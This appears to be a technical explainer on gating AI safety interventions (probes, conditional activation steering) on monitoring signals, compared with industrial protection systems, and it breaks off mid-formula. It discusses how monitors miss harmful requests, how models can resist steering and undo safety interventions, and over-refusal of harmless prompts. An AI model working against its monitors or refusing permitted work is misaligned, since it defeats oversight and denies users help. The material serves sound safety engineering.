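# Gating an AI intervention on a separate monitoring signal

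## The parts of a gated intervention

A gated intervention is a change to a system's behaviour that takes effect only when a monitor triggers it. Industrial plants have used this arrangement for decades. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a vessel, and a valve opens if the pressure passes a set limit. AI developers now use the same arrangement with large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, to stop them from giving dangerous help without changing their ordinary answers.

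Suppose a company runs a public chat assistant. As the assistant writes, a small classifier scores the user's question and the answer so far from 0 to 1 for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The company has set the limit at 0.9. When one user asks how vaccines work, the score stays near 0.02 and the answer goes out unchanged. When another asks for help with a chemical weapon, the assistant begins to comply, although its training should have led it to decline. The score rises above 0.9, and the software around the model replaces the answer with a short refusal.

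In this example, the monitored signal is a set of activations, which are numbers computed inside the model. The monitor is the classifier, of a type that researchers call a probe. The threshold is 0.9, and the monitor and threshold together make up the trigger. The gate is the branch in the software that chooses between the answer and the refusal, and the actuator is the mechanism that displays the refusal. The gate and actuator are separate, though easy to confuse, since the company could replace the refusal with a reply from a weaker model without changing the gate.

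*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes a flare system with the same parts. A transmitter measures the gas pressure in a drum, a logic unit compares the reading with a setpoint, and a normally closed valve opens to send the gas to the flare.

Some real assistants use systems similar to the one in the chat example. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind has put into its Gemini models against misuse for cyberattacks. These probes score only the user's prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that scores the whole exchange while the model is still answering. The chat example is a simplified version of that system.

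### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds the result of its own computation. The lists at each layer are called activations. The model uses the top layer's activations to predict the next token. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) used a version of Llama 3.1 that has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at every layer. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, but Lee and colleagues observed that different categories of prompt produce distinct patterns in them.

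A probe is a small classifier that picks up such patterns. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ the squeezing function. To find w and b, developers run labelled harmful and harmless examples through the model and record the activations. They then adjust w and b, but not the model itself, until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The trigger fires whenever the score exceeds the threshold, which engineers often write as τ.

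Each token in a text has its own list, so the designer has to choose how to combine the lists. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averages over the whole prompt. Cunningham and colleagues score every token and, during training, average the scores over a sliding window, because otherwise a single extremely high score could flag a harmless exchange.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. The model already computes its activations, so the monitor adds only the small sum above. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as a full language model that read and classified each prompt, while using less than one ten-thousandth of the compute.

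A steering vector uses the same numbers for a different purpose: it changes them. The usual recipe, as *GAPS* (2026) describes it, is to average the activations over examples of the behaviour one wants, average them over examples of the behaviour one does not want, and subtract. The difference is a direction, v, which the developer adds to the model's activations h during generation:

h′ = h + α · v

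The factor α sets the strength. The text can become incoherent if α is too large, and the intervention may do nothing if it is too small. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding one such vector makes chat models refuse even harmless instructions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the claim of a single direction. It examined eleven refusal directions and found that the typical form of the refusal, such as claiming to lack the ability, varied with the direction, so a developer has several refusal vectors to choose from.

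In the chat example, a steering vector could replace the ready-made refusal. The gate would open as before, and the vector would steer the model to write the refusal itself. Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering works this way, with both the monitor and the actuator inside the model.

With steering, the gate can also be partly open. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) computes a gate value g between 0 and 1 for every token, then blends the original and steered activations with weights 1 − g and g. This has no counterpart when the actuator replaces one text with another, such as a refusal, because a mix of the two texts would be useless.

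### Why act only sometimes

If the company left its actuator on for every input, it wouldn't need a monitor, but the intervention would also change the model's responses to harmless inputs. Lee and colleagues asked a small model to name two countries that use the euro. With the refusal vector always on, the model declined. With the gated version, it answered as it ordinarily would, including the mistake of listing the European Union as the first country.

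The damage can also be stranger than a needless refusal. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from the topic of bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content, and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest with two sons. Under two of the always-on methods, the model switched to writing computer code, while under the gated versions it continued the story.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested gating on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For each harmful prompt that a model had answered, the team wrote ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure and five that reused its alarming words. Without steering, Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma model responded to 98.8% of the harmless neighbours without refusing. This fell to 28.4% under always-on refusal steering, but only to 76.8% under conditional activation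 steering, which is gated. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 58.4% to 41.2% under always-on steering and to 57.9% under gated steering.

Always-on interventions do not always cause losses this large. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), those that strengthened refusal also raised refusal of benign prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points, but they caused little or no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and some loss on coding and tool use. The more an actuator harms performance on ordinary inputs, the more there is to gain from a gate that switches it off for them.

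A gated intervention fails whenever its trigger fails. On PatchBench, Gemma refused 87.1% of the harmful prompts and their close variants with always-on steering, but only 58.5% with the gated method.

### Trigger errors and actuator errors

A trigger can go wrong in two ways. A missed demand is a hazardous case in which it does not fire; statisticians call this a false negative. A spurious trip is an intervention with no hazard behind it, a false positive. Set against the correct decisions, they give four outcomes, here for the chat assistant:

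| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | Correct trip: a refusal replaces the dangerous answer | Spurious trip: a refusal replaces a harmless answer |
| Trigger stays silent | Missed demand: the dangerous answer reaches the user | Correct silence: the harmless answer reaches the user |

The missed-demand rate is the share of dangerous exchanges (left-hand column) that don't trigger the intervention (lower cell). The spurious-trip rate is the share of harmless exchanges (right-hand column) that do trigger it (upper cell). Lowering the threshold reduces the first rate but raises the second. At 0.5 instead of 0.9, the company would catch more dangerous exchanges but also refuse more people who asked harmless questions, such as which cleaning products they must never mix.

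Published figures for false alarms differ widely, largely because they come from different kinds of harmless prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts chosen because they sound harmful. Cunningham and colleagues ran their full system, in which a probe is only the first stage, on real traffic and found that it flagged 0.05% of it. Even if every flag was a mistake, that is five needless refusals in 10,000 exchanges. The two figures are not interchangeable, because most questions in real traffic do not sound harmful.

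Missed demands are harder to count in real use because nothing happens when they occur. On test prompts, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that a monitor reading activations at the tokens of the user's request caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did. This is a concern for the chat example, where the probe's purpose is to catch what the model's training lets through.

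The actuator can also fail after a correct trip. It may have no effect, for example when the refusal appears after the user has already read the dangerous part of the answer. Always-on steering lets researchers measure this error separately, because without a trigger no demand can be missed. In tests by Canesse and colleagues, four models still answered between 4% and 13% of harmful prompts with the refusal vector switched on throughout. The true share is probably a little lower, since their automatic scorer missed some refusals that human readers recognised.

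The other actuator error is a harmful side effect. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering models to be more willing to help also lowered their refusal rate for harmful requests, from 90% to 68% for one Gemma model and from 90% to 83% for a Llama 2 model. In an industrial plant, a shutdown valve can likewise do damage even when it closes correctly. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list lost production, stress on equipment, and new hazards while the plant is being restored among the possible consequences of an unneeded activation.

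Results for a whole gated system usually mix the two kinds of error. Gemma failed to refuse 41.5% of the harmful prompts under conditional steering, compared with 12.9% under always-on steering. The difference suggests that missed demands account for most of the failures, but it isn't proof, because the researchers tuned each method separately and the actuators may have differed in strength.

With the error rates in hand, the choice between gated and always-on becomes a small calculation. Let p be the share of hazardous cases, m the missed-demand rate and f the spurious-trip rate. Let c be the cost of intervening in a harmless case and L the loss from a hazard that gets through, and assume that the actuator always works. An always-on intervention then costs (1 − p)c per case on average, and a gated one costs (1 − p)fc + pmL. The gate is the better choice as long as

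p · m · L < (1 − p)(1 − f) · c

Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is hazardous, and that the trigger misses a fifth of those and trips on one harmless exchange in a thousand. The gate is then better than intervening on every exchange unless a missed hazard is more than about 50,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. Nobody would claim that ratio for rude language, but it is not absurd for help with a chemical weapon. A company that took it seriously would want a much lower threshold or a better monitor before relying on the gate.

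### Alarms and continuous control

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes between alarm systems, protection systems and process control, all of which monitor signals in industrial plants. A gated intervention corresponds to a protection system.

An alarm has a person in place of the gate and actuator. *Alarm Management*, a guide from the consultancy exida, gives the industry definition of an alarm as a sound or visible sign that tells an operator about an abnormal condition requiring a timely response. If the chat company sent every score above 0.9 to a human reviewer and let the answer through in the meantime, it would have an alarm. A threshold alone doesn't make an alarm, because engineers can also use a limit just to record data or to set off a control action, as exida points out. Cunningham and colleagues got their figure of 0.05% from a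 shadow deployment, in which the trigger has no actuator or operator, so classifiers score live traffic and nothing acts on their verdicts.

Continuous control, by contrast, acts all the time. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, distinguishes demand mode from continuous mode by what the safety function does in normal operation. Lundteigen and colleagues summarise the distinction: a function in demand mode acts only on demand, to bring the process into a specified safe state, while one in continuous mode keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. They interpret a "demand" as a predefined state or event that requires a response. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, a supplier's page with extracts from a related standard, gives anti-lock brakes as an example of demand mode, and furnace burner control and aircraft fly-by-wire systems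 as examples of continuous mode.

A dangerous fault in a continuous controller leads to a hazard unless something else prevents it, while a fault in a gated function can go unnoticed until the next demand. Engineers therefore often rate gated functions by their probability of failure on demand instead of by failures per hour. The standard also divides demand mode into low and high demand, with the threshold at one demand per year. The flare system, with two to five demands a year, counts as high-demand, and a popular chat assistant would presumably pass the threshold within a day.

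An always-on steering vector applies the same steering to every input and measures nothing, so it is not continuous control in this sense. The partly open gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues is much closer, because it adjusts its strength at every token and rarely shuts completely. Whether to call it a gate or a controller is partly a matter of taste.

According to HSE, alarm, protection and control systems may be independent or may share elements such as logic and utilities. But the standard picture of a plant's defences, which Lundteigen and Rausand present in their teaching slides as a series of layers, relies on the assumption that each layer is independent of the others. The chat example does not fully meet this assumption, because the probe takes its input from the same model whose answers it screens.

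## What it means to separate the trigger from the actuator

In the chat example, the probe reads the model's activations, and software outside the model issues the refusal. "Separate" has at least five senses, and whether the trigger and actuator are separate here depends on which one we mean.

### Five senses of separation

The table gives a yes-or-no test for each sense of separation and applies it to two versions of the chat assistant. A yes means the trigger and actuator are separate in that sense.

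| Sense | Test | Ready-made refusal | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | Does the monitor read a different quantity from the one the actuator changes? | Yes: it reads activations, and the actuator changes text | Often no: both may use the same activations |
| Separate data | Could a mislabelled example spoil one part and leave the other intact? | Yes: a fixed text needs no training | Partly: developers may use the same harmful prompts for both |
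| Separate platforms | If the hardware or software of one part crashes, does the other keep running? | Partly: the refusal is outside the model, but the probe needs the model's activations | No: both run inside the model |
| Separate replacement | Can a developer swap one part and leave the other as it is? | Yes | Usually, after adjusting the strength |
| Independent action | Does the intervention still work if the system it corrects is faulty or counteracts it? | Yes | No |

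Two signals can be different quantities and still depend on each other. The model computes its text from its activations, so a disturbance in the activations can make the probe's output wrong and change the answer at the same time. In the partly open gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, the trigger and the actuator even use the same quantity, because at each layer the gate reads a token's activations and the steering then alters them. Gates at later layers therefore read activations that earlier steering has changed, although the researchers fitted every gate on unsteered activations.

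The same system uses partly separate data for its gate and its steering. The team used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences as targets for the steering, and 32 more as neutral controls. They trained the gate to tell toxic sentences from controls, and fitted the steering to move toxic sentences towards the targets. Both parts rely on the same toxic sentences, so if those included insults but no threats, the gate might stay shut for a threat, and the steering might do little about it even with the gate open.

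When the model and the probe share a platform, the danger is a fault that stops the probe while the model keeps writing, such as an error in the code that passes on the scores. A crash of the server that runs both is not dangerous in this way, because the user gets no answer.

The trigger is easier to replace when it passes little information to the actuator. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a classifier only to detect whether an input is about shutting the model down. If it is, the system tries up to five steering strengths and picks the smallest that changes the response enough. A replacement classifier would only have to classify inputs correctly. In the design of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, by contrast, the probe's score is the steering strength. A replacement probe that ranked every sentence in the same order but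 gave higher scores would make the steering stronger.

Their actuator is easy to swap because the gate is trained without the steering method. They combined the gate with three existing steering methods, adjusting the overall strength each time. On the smaller of two Qwen models, adding the gate lowered the toxicity score from 13.7% to 8.6% with one method, from 16.5% to 11.8% with a second, and from 9.8% to 4.0% with the third.

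Parts that developers train together are harder to swap. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compared gates for different behaviours before and after joint training. The average product of two gates' strengths rose from 0.08 to 0.46, and the share of cases in which they had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. This comparison was between gates rather than between a gate and its actuator, but the difficulty would be similar. Joint training adjusts each part to work with the other, so a developer who replaces one may have to retrain the other.

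A steering vector differs most from a ready-made refusal in how independently it acts. The vector changes numbers halfway through the model's computation, and the remaining layers still have to turn them into a refusal. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off the topic of a question and found that they sometimes recovered while the steering was still on, writing something like "wait, that's not right" and returning to the question. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 made these explicit restarts at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models made them less often.

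The rate is low, and the steering in this experiment pushed the model towards irrelevance, not refusal. But as McKenzie and colleagues note, the model cannot distinguish harmful from beneficial steering, so the same recovery could undo a safety intervention.

### Relief valves and pressure protection systems

A spring-loaded relief valve is a safety device with no separate trigger, which makes it hard to equate separation with safety. Chemical Processing's *Consider HIPS for Reactive Processes* describes it as a simple mechanical device that opens when the pressure exceeds a set level. A spring holds the valve shut until the fluid's pressure overcomes it, and then the fluid escapes, for example to a flare. The pressure is both the monitored signal and the force that moves the valve, and the spring sets the threshold, so nobody could remove the trigger and leave the actuator in place.

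A high-integrity pressure protection system does a similar job. Like the flare system, it has separate transmitters, a logic unit and valves, but its valves close to cut off the source of the pressure. Engineers can duplicate any of these parts. They might fit three transmitters and require two of them to agree, so that one faulty reading cannot shut the plant down or prevent a shutdown.

The relief valve fails the tests for separate signals, platforms and replacement, but it easily passes the test for independent action because it needs no electricity, computer or help from the plant's control system. The pressure protection system has separate parts, but its designers have to work to make it independent of the plant. HSE's *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers* covers such systems on risers, the pipes that connect a seabed pipeline to an offshore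 platform. It recommends spring-loaded valves that close when the power fails, and it recommends that the basic function run autonomously, with no way for anyone to inhibit it.

The word "separate" covers two relationships. Signals, data, platforms and replacement concern how the trigger relates to the actuator, while independent action concerns how the whole intervention relates to the system it corrects. A design can do well on one and badly on the other. Independent action is usually more important when the main system has a dangerous fault.

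### The monitor-actuator pair

Literature on vehicle software uses some of the same words differently. In a monitor-actuator pair, the "actuator" is the main controller, the computer that the monitor checks. In a car with an electronic throttle, for example, this computer reads the position of the accelerator pedal and calculates how far to open the throttle. A second chip, the monitor, reads the inputs and the resulting command. If the command is unreasonable, perhaps because the driver is pressing the brake, the monitor resets the main controller or closes the throttle.

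In the chat example, the language model corresponds to this "actuator," and the ready-made refusal corresponds to the electrical line through which the monitor resets the controller.

Philip Koopman, an embedded software safety engineer, says the monitor must be able to mitigate a fault without any help from the main controller. Sending the controller's software a request to reset itself is bad practice because faulty software may never carry it out. The controller must also be unable to block the reset, even by accident. The monitor therefore needs its own chip or other isolated hardware, and a direct way to put the system into a safe state.

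A ready-made refusal follows the part of the rule about mitigation, because the serving software can discard the model's answer whatever the model does. But this setup does not meet the hardware requirement if the probe runs on the same chips as the model. Refusal steering breaks the rule more seriously, because it relies on the model to write the refusal after that same model has begun to give a dangerous answer.

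### Decision points and enforcement points

Computer security has its own names for the two halves of a gated system. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from the US standards agency NIST for networks that don't grant access just because a request comes from inside the network. In this model, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection.

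Suppose an employee's laptop requests access to a personnel database. Software on the laptop forwards the request to the decision point, which has two parts. A policy engine decides whether to grant access based on the employee's identity and privileges, the state of the laptop and reports of current threats. A policy administrator carries out the decision. If the engine grants access, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database. The administrator can also close the channel later, for instance after a security alert.

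This design has separate signals, since the engine evaluates people and devices while the gateway controls a connection. The decisions and the employee's data travel by different routes, which network engineers call the control plane and the data plane. The gateway can also act independently of the laptop, so it can still refuse the connection if an intruder tampers with the laptop's software.

However, Rose and colleagues describe the components as logical ones, and a single machine may do the work of several. A buyer who hears that a product has separate decision and enforcement points therefore still doesn't know whether one crash would stop both.

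A zero-trust gateway and the chat example also have different defaults. The gateway keeps the connection closed until it receives approval, so it blocks new access if the decision point stops responding. In the chat example, the answer goes out unless the trigger fires, so every answer goes out when the probe sends no output. A designer who separates the trigger from the actuator has to choose what the actuator does when no verdict arrives.

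### AlphaSteer's built-in condition

Software can also combine the condition and the action in one calculation. Ordinary refusal steering adds the same refusal vector, r, to every activation. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, calculate the addition from the activation h itself:

h′ = h + λ · Δh

Here Δ is a matrix and λ sets the strength. The aim is for Δh to be close to zero on harmless prompts and close to r on malicious ones.

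To achieve this, the team first collected activations from many benign prompts and looked for their null space, the set of directions at right angles to all of those activations. Few directions meet this condition exactly for real activations, so the team also included those that came closest. A projection matrix, P, keeps only the part of an activation that lies in these directions, which makes Ph almost zero for a benign prompt. The team then fitted a second matrix, applied after P, that maps the activations of malicious prompts as closely as possible to r. The product of the two matrices is Δ.

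No classifier runs and no threshold decides anything, so the condition is inside the actuator. On paper, though, it is possible to take it out again. Because the target is the same vector r for every malicious prompt, the published solution simplifies to

Δh = (w · h) r

where w is a list of weights. The factor w · h is a probe score without the squeezing function or threshold, near 0 for benign prompts and near 1 for malicious ones. A developer could put a different refusal vector in place of r and keep w. AlphaSteer thus passes the replacement test, at least within one layer, although it has no separate signal or platform.

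The trigger and the actuator are harder to separate in the *GAPS* method, which decides at every step which numbers in an activation to steer. Steering only some of the numbers changes the direction of the steering vector as well as its length, so the decision about when to act also affects how the system acts.

### The case for separation and its objections

The argument for building the trigger and actuator as separate parts rests on four premises:

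1. Designers can optimise each part for its own job.
2. Engineers can test and replace each part alone.
3. Separate parts fail together less often.
4. Acting on demand costs less than acting all the time.

Detection and correction call for different examples. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that when the target is narrow, such as a few refusal phrases, the neutral examples should cover a broad range of text. Otherwise the system may start refusing unrelated requests. If the gate and the steering are separate, the gate can learn from the broad set and the steering from the narrow one.

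But parts that developers optimise separately may not work well together, and joint training may do as well or better. When the same team trained the gate and steering together, the toxicity score fell from 2.3% to as little as 0.9% on Google's Gemma 2, but rose from 4.0% to at least 5.2% on the smaller Qwen model. These results, from one steering method and three fairly small models, suggest that separate training does little harm and sometimes helps.

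AI developers can already test each part alone, by running the probe in a shadow deployment and by leaving the refusal vector on, but neither test covers the connection between them. HSE notes that protection on a liquids pipeline may have to close quickly. A transmitter and a valve could each pass their own test while the delays between them made the chain too slow.

Sometimes nothing connects the trigger to the actuator. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, says that many organisations can score the risk of what their AI systems do, but the work goes ahead whatever the score because nobody has built an enforcement point into the live process. It also warns that a control layer becomes a new point of failure if nobody has defined how it should behave when part of it is down.

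Engineers in the process industries have had similar reservations about instrumented protection. *Choosing HIPS over PRV* (2018) accepts that an instrumented system can protect a vessel at least as well as a relief valve, but describes it as more complex and says that achieving that protection in a working plant takes significant effort beyond rigorous design and management. *Using Instrumented Systems for Overpressure Protection* reports that the fourth edition of API 521, an oil-industry guide, recommended such systems only where relief devices, whose trigger and actuator cannot be separated, were impractical.

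The danger is that the intervention fails at the same time as the defence it backs up. In the chat example, that defence is the model's own refusal training, and the dangerous request is one that gets past both the training and the probe. The premise about failing together is misleading if it refers to the trigger and actuator. The intervention needs both to work, so the hazard gets through if either fails, and a double failure is no worse in a given exchange than a single one.

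In its guidance on risers, HSE applies this reasoning to hardware. It prefers a relief valve combined with an ordinary pressure trip to two instrumented systems, noting that the relief valve works by different means and so fails in different ways. Two instrumented systems that use the same technology will always share some causes of failure. HSE gives the example of hydrates, which are ice-like solids, forming in the valves.

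Running two systems on separate machines does not prevent them from making the same mistake. Programs that different people wrote independently to the same specification have failed on the same inputs much more often than they would if their failures were unrelated. Similarly, a company could gain little from putting its probe on a separate server if it trained the probe on the same harmful examples it used to train the model to refuse, because a request unlike any of those examples might get past both. Training the probe on different data would help more with this kind of failure than running it on different hardware.

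The benefit of intervening only when needed was large on PatchBench and larger in tests by Sheng and colleagues. A Llama 3.1 model answered only 4% of the safe questions in a test of excessive refusal when the refusal vector was always on, compared with 92.4% without steering and 91.2% with AlphaSteer.

But a gate can fail to trigger the intervention when it is needed. On malicious prompts designed to get around refusals, a Qwen 2.5 model refused every time with the always-on vector, 97.3% of the time with AlphaSteer, and 67.3% of the time with conditional activation steering.

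A badly set gate can impair a model more than steering without a gate. In the same comparison, all three models solved none of the problems on two mathematics tests under conditional activation steering, apparently because the trigger misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. The Llama model with the refusal vector always on still solved 37% of the problems on one test and 65% on the other. The way the team set the condition probably explains much of the conditional method's failure, since Canesse and colleagues found almost no loss on a broad knowledge test with the same method and a different model.

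For risers, HSE prefers a pipe strong enough to hold the highest pressure that could reach it, so that preventing a burst doesn't depend on a trip working. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be one that lacks the dangerous knowledge, so that it couldn't release that knowledge even if the monitor missed a request. A weaker pipe with instrumented protection may be cheaper to build, but its operator may spend more on testing and maintenance. HSE cites Gyrfalcon, a single-well development in the Gulf of Mexico, as evidence that the strong pipe can be practicable. It advises against relying on instruments as the only defence against a potential catastrophe where there is a practicable alternative.

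## Conditional activation steering, a gate inside the model

Conditional activation steering puts a gate in front of the steering vector. Most versions fit one formula, which *GAPS* gives in this form:

h′ = h + α · g(h) · v

The activations h are the monitored signal. The trigger is the function g, which computes a score from h and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. That number, g(h), is the gate. The actuator adds the steering vector v at strength α. The activations pass through unchanged when g(h) is 0 and receive the full steering when it is 1, so always-on steering is the special case in which g(h) is 1 for every input.

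### A worked example in three dimensions

In this invented example, a model computes three numbers per token instead of thousands. The trigger compares the direction of the activations with a condition vector c = (1, 2, 2), which points roughly to where harmful prompts lie. It uses cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The gate opens if the similarity exceeds 0.7. The steering vector is v = (1, 0, −1), and the strength α is 2.

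A request for help with a chemical weapon produces the activations h = (2, 2, 1). Both h and c have length 3, so the similarity is

(2·1 + 2·2 + 1·2) / (3·3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

This is above 0.7, so g(h) = 1 and the activations become (2, 2, 1) + 2·(1, 0, −1) = (4, 2, −1).

A question about vaccines produces h = (2, −1, 2), also of length 3. The similarity is (2 − 2 + 4)/9 = 4/9 ≈ 0.44. The gate therefore stays shut, so the activations remain (2, −1, 2).

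The formula uses h twice, but the trigger and the actuator can work at different layers. The model computes its layers in order, so the trigger can read an early layer and the actuator can change a later one.

### How CAST finds its two vectors

Lee and colleagues introduced this kind of gate, called conditional activation steering (CAST), in September 2024. They call v the behaviour vector and c the condition vector, and extract each from two contrasting sets of examples.

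For the behaviour vector, they combined each of 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't") and 100 of a willing answer ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded the activations over the openings alone. Both sides of a pair share the same instruction, so the main difference is whether the reply refuses or complies.

The condition vector has to capture the request instead. To build it, the team had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and matched each with a random instruction from Alpaca, a public collection of mostly harmless tasks. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt.

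For both vectors, the team then subtracted the overall mean at each layer and found the direction along which the resulting activations vary most, called the first principal component. The calculation ignores the labels, so this direction isn't guaranteed to run from the harmless prompts to the harmful ones, but it will if harmfulness is the largest difference among the prompts.

To check a new prompt, CAST projects the activations onto c and measures the cosine similarity between the activations and their own projection. Algebraically, this is the absolute value of the similarity in the worked example, so activations pointing directly away from c score as high as those pointing along it. (In practice the team also put the projection through a squashing function, which changes the values somewhat.)

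The remaining settings are which layer to read, what threshold to use, and whether the gate should open above or below that threshold. A grid search tries the combinations, usually over the first half of the layers, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of gate openings that were correct and the share of harmful prompts that opened the gate.

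The best layer and gate condition differ a great deal between models. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open eight-billion-parameter model that seldom refuses anything, the search chose layer 7 and a gate that opens when the similarity is below 0.048. For Zephyr, another open model, it chose layer 2 and a gate that opens when the similarity is above 0.558. A developer therefore can't reuse one model's threshold on another.

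The team set the steering strength and the steered layers by hand. In Hermes 2 Pro, the behaviour vector acts at layers 15 and 17 to 24, after the gate's check at layer 7. Once the gate opens, it stays open for the rest of the answer.

### What the gate changed in tests

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal, and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of prompts that four of the models refused. These four show the range of results.

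| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always-on | Harmful: gated | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always-on | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5, 32 billion parameters | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

With its gate, Hermes 2 Pro behaved much like a model trained to refuse harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones, and an older Llama 2 model refused 88.4% and 3.0%.

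The always-on columns let us estimate how often the gate opened. Suppose Hermes 2 Pro refuses 98.0% of harmful prompts when the gate is open and its usual 19.3% when it is shut. An overall refusal rate of 83.3% then means the gate opened for about 81% of the harmful prompts. The same calculation gives about 1.5% for the harmless prompts. Nearly all of the shortfall from always-on steering therefore comes from the gate failing to open on harmful prompts. In Danube 3, the steering itself is also weak, since the model answered almost a quarter of the harmful prompts with the vector always on.

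The largest model refused slightly more harmful prompts with the gate than with always-on steering. This could not happen if the vector only ever added refusals, so perhaps the steering sometimes prevented a refusal that the model would have written by itself.

The scoring and the choice of prompts both make these figures less reliable. The team counted a response as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "illegal", "harmful" and "consequences", so a response that helped with a crime but mentioned that it was illegal would count as a refusal. The training prompts were variations on SORRY-Bench and samples from Alpaca, the same two sources as the test prompts, so the gate may partly have learned to tell the two collections apart. Alpaca also contains few prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. On PatchBench, which includes harmless prompts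 similar to harmful ones, the same method caused many more needless refusals.

Choosing the threshold by F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts also tunes the gate for traffic in which half of all requests are harmful. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a gate with the estimated rates for Hermes 2 Pro would trigger by mistake about 190 times for each time it triggered correctly.

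### Combining conditions

A developer may want rules more specific than "refuse if harmful". Lee and colleagues tried this with five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They had a language model rewrite 1,300 ordinary instructions to fit each category while keeping the sentence structure similar. For example, "write three adjectives that describe a day" became "write three aspects of copyright law" in the legal version. A condition vector for one category has to capture the subject, because sentence structure is a poor clue to the category.

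With several condition vectors, an "or" rule opens the gate if any of the scores passes its own threshold:

g(h) = 1 if the hate-speech score or the legal-opinion score passes its threshold, and 0 otherwise

Each condition can use a different layer. In Llama 3.1, the grid search chose layer 7 for hate speech, layer 4 for legal opinions and layer 3 for crime.

An "or" rule catches more, but its false positives also add up. If five conditions each tripped on 1.5% of harmless prompts, the combined gate would trip on up to 7.5% of them.

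The comparison can also be reversed, so that the gate opens when a prompt does not match the condition vector. A company that wants an assistant to discuss only health can train one vector for health and have the model refuse everything else, which makes refusal the default, as in the zero-trust gateway. This approach also worked for subjects missing from the training data, such as gambling and malware, because the condition only has to match the permitted subject. It worked less well when the permitted subject resembled others. In tests, a model restricted to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions, because legal questions overlap with many other kinds.

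Rules can also remove refusals by subtracting the behaviour vector when a condition holds. When Lee and colleagues combined such a rule with others that added refusals, the added refusals tended to become weaker. This is expected if a prompt meets both conditions, because one rule then subtracts what the other adds.

### A gate value for every token

CAST makes one yes-or-no decision about the whole prompt, whereas Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) sets a gate value for each token at each steered layer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues released DSAS in December 2025 and revised it in July 2026.

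The team used three sets of examples. The source set contained examples to steer away from, the target set contained examples to steer towards, and the control set contained neutral examples. In the banana experiment, the source set contained sentences about bananas and the target set contained refusals. The control set contained sentences of the same form about other things, such as the scientific name of the domestic cat instead of that of the banana plant.

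At each layer, the gate is a logistic probe, σ(w · h + b), that separates source from control. One difficulty in training it is that nobody has labelled which token makes a sentence toxic, so the team trained each probe on the average activations of whole sentences, even though the probe later scores single tokens.

The other difficulty is the small number of examples. With 64 sentences and well over a thousand numbers per token, some straight boundary will separate the two sets perfectly even if the numbers are noise. The team therefore reduced the activations to their five main directions of variation before fitting the probe. They then folded this reduction into the probe's weights, so each gate needs only one weighted sum per token when in use.

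The gate value then blends the original activations with the steered ones:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

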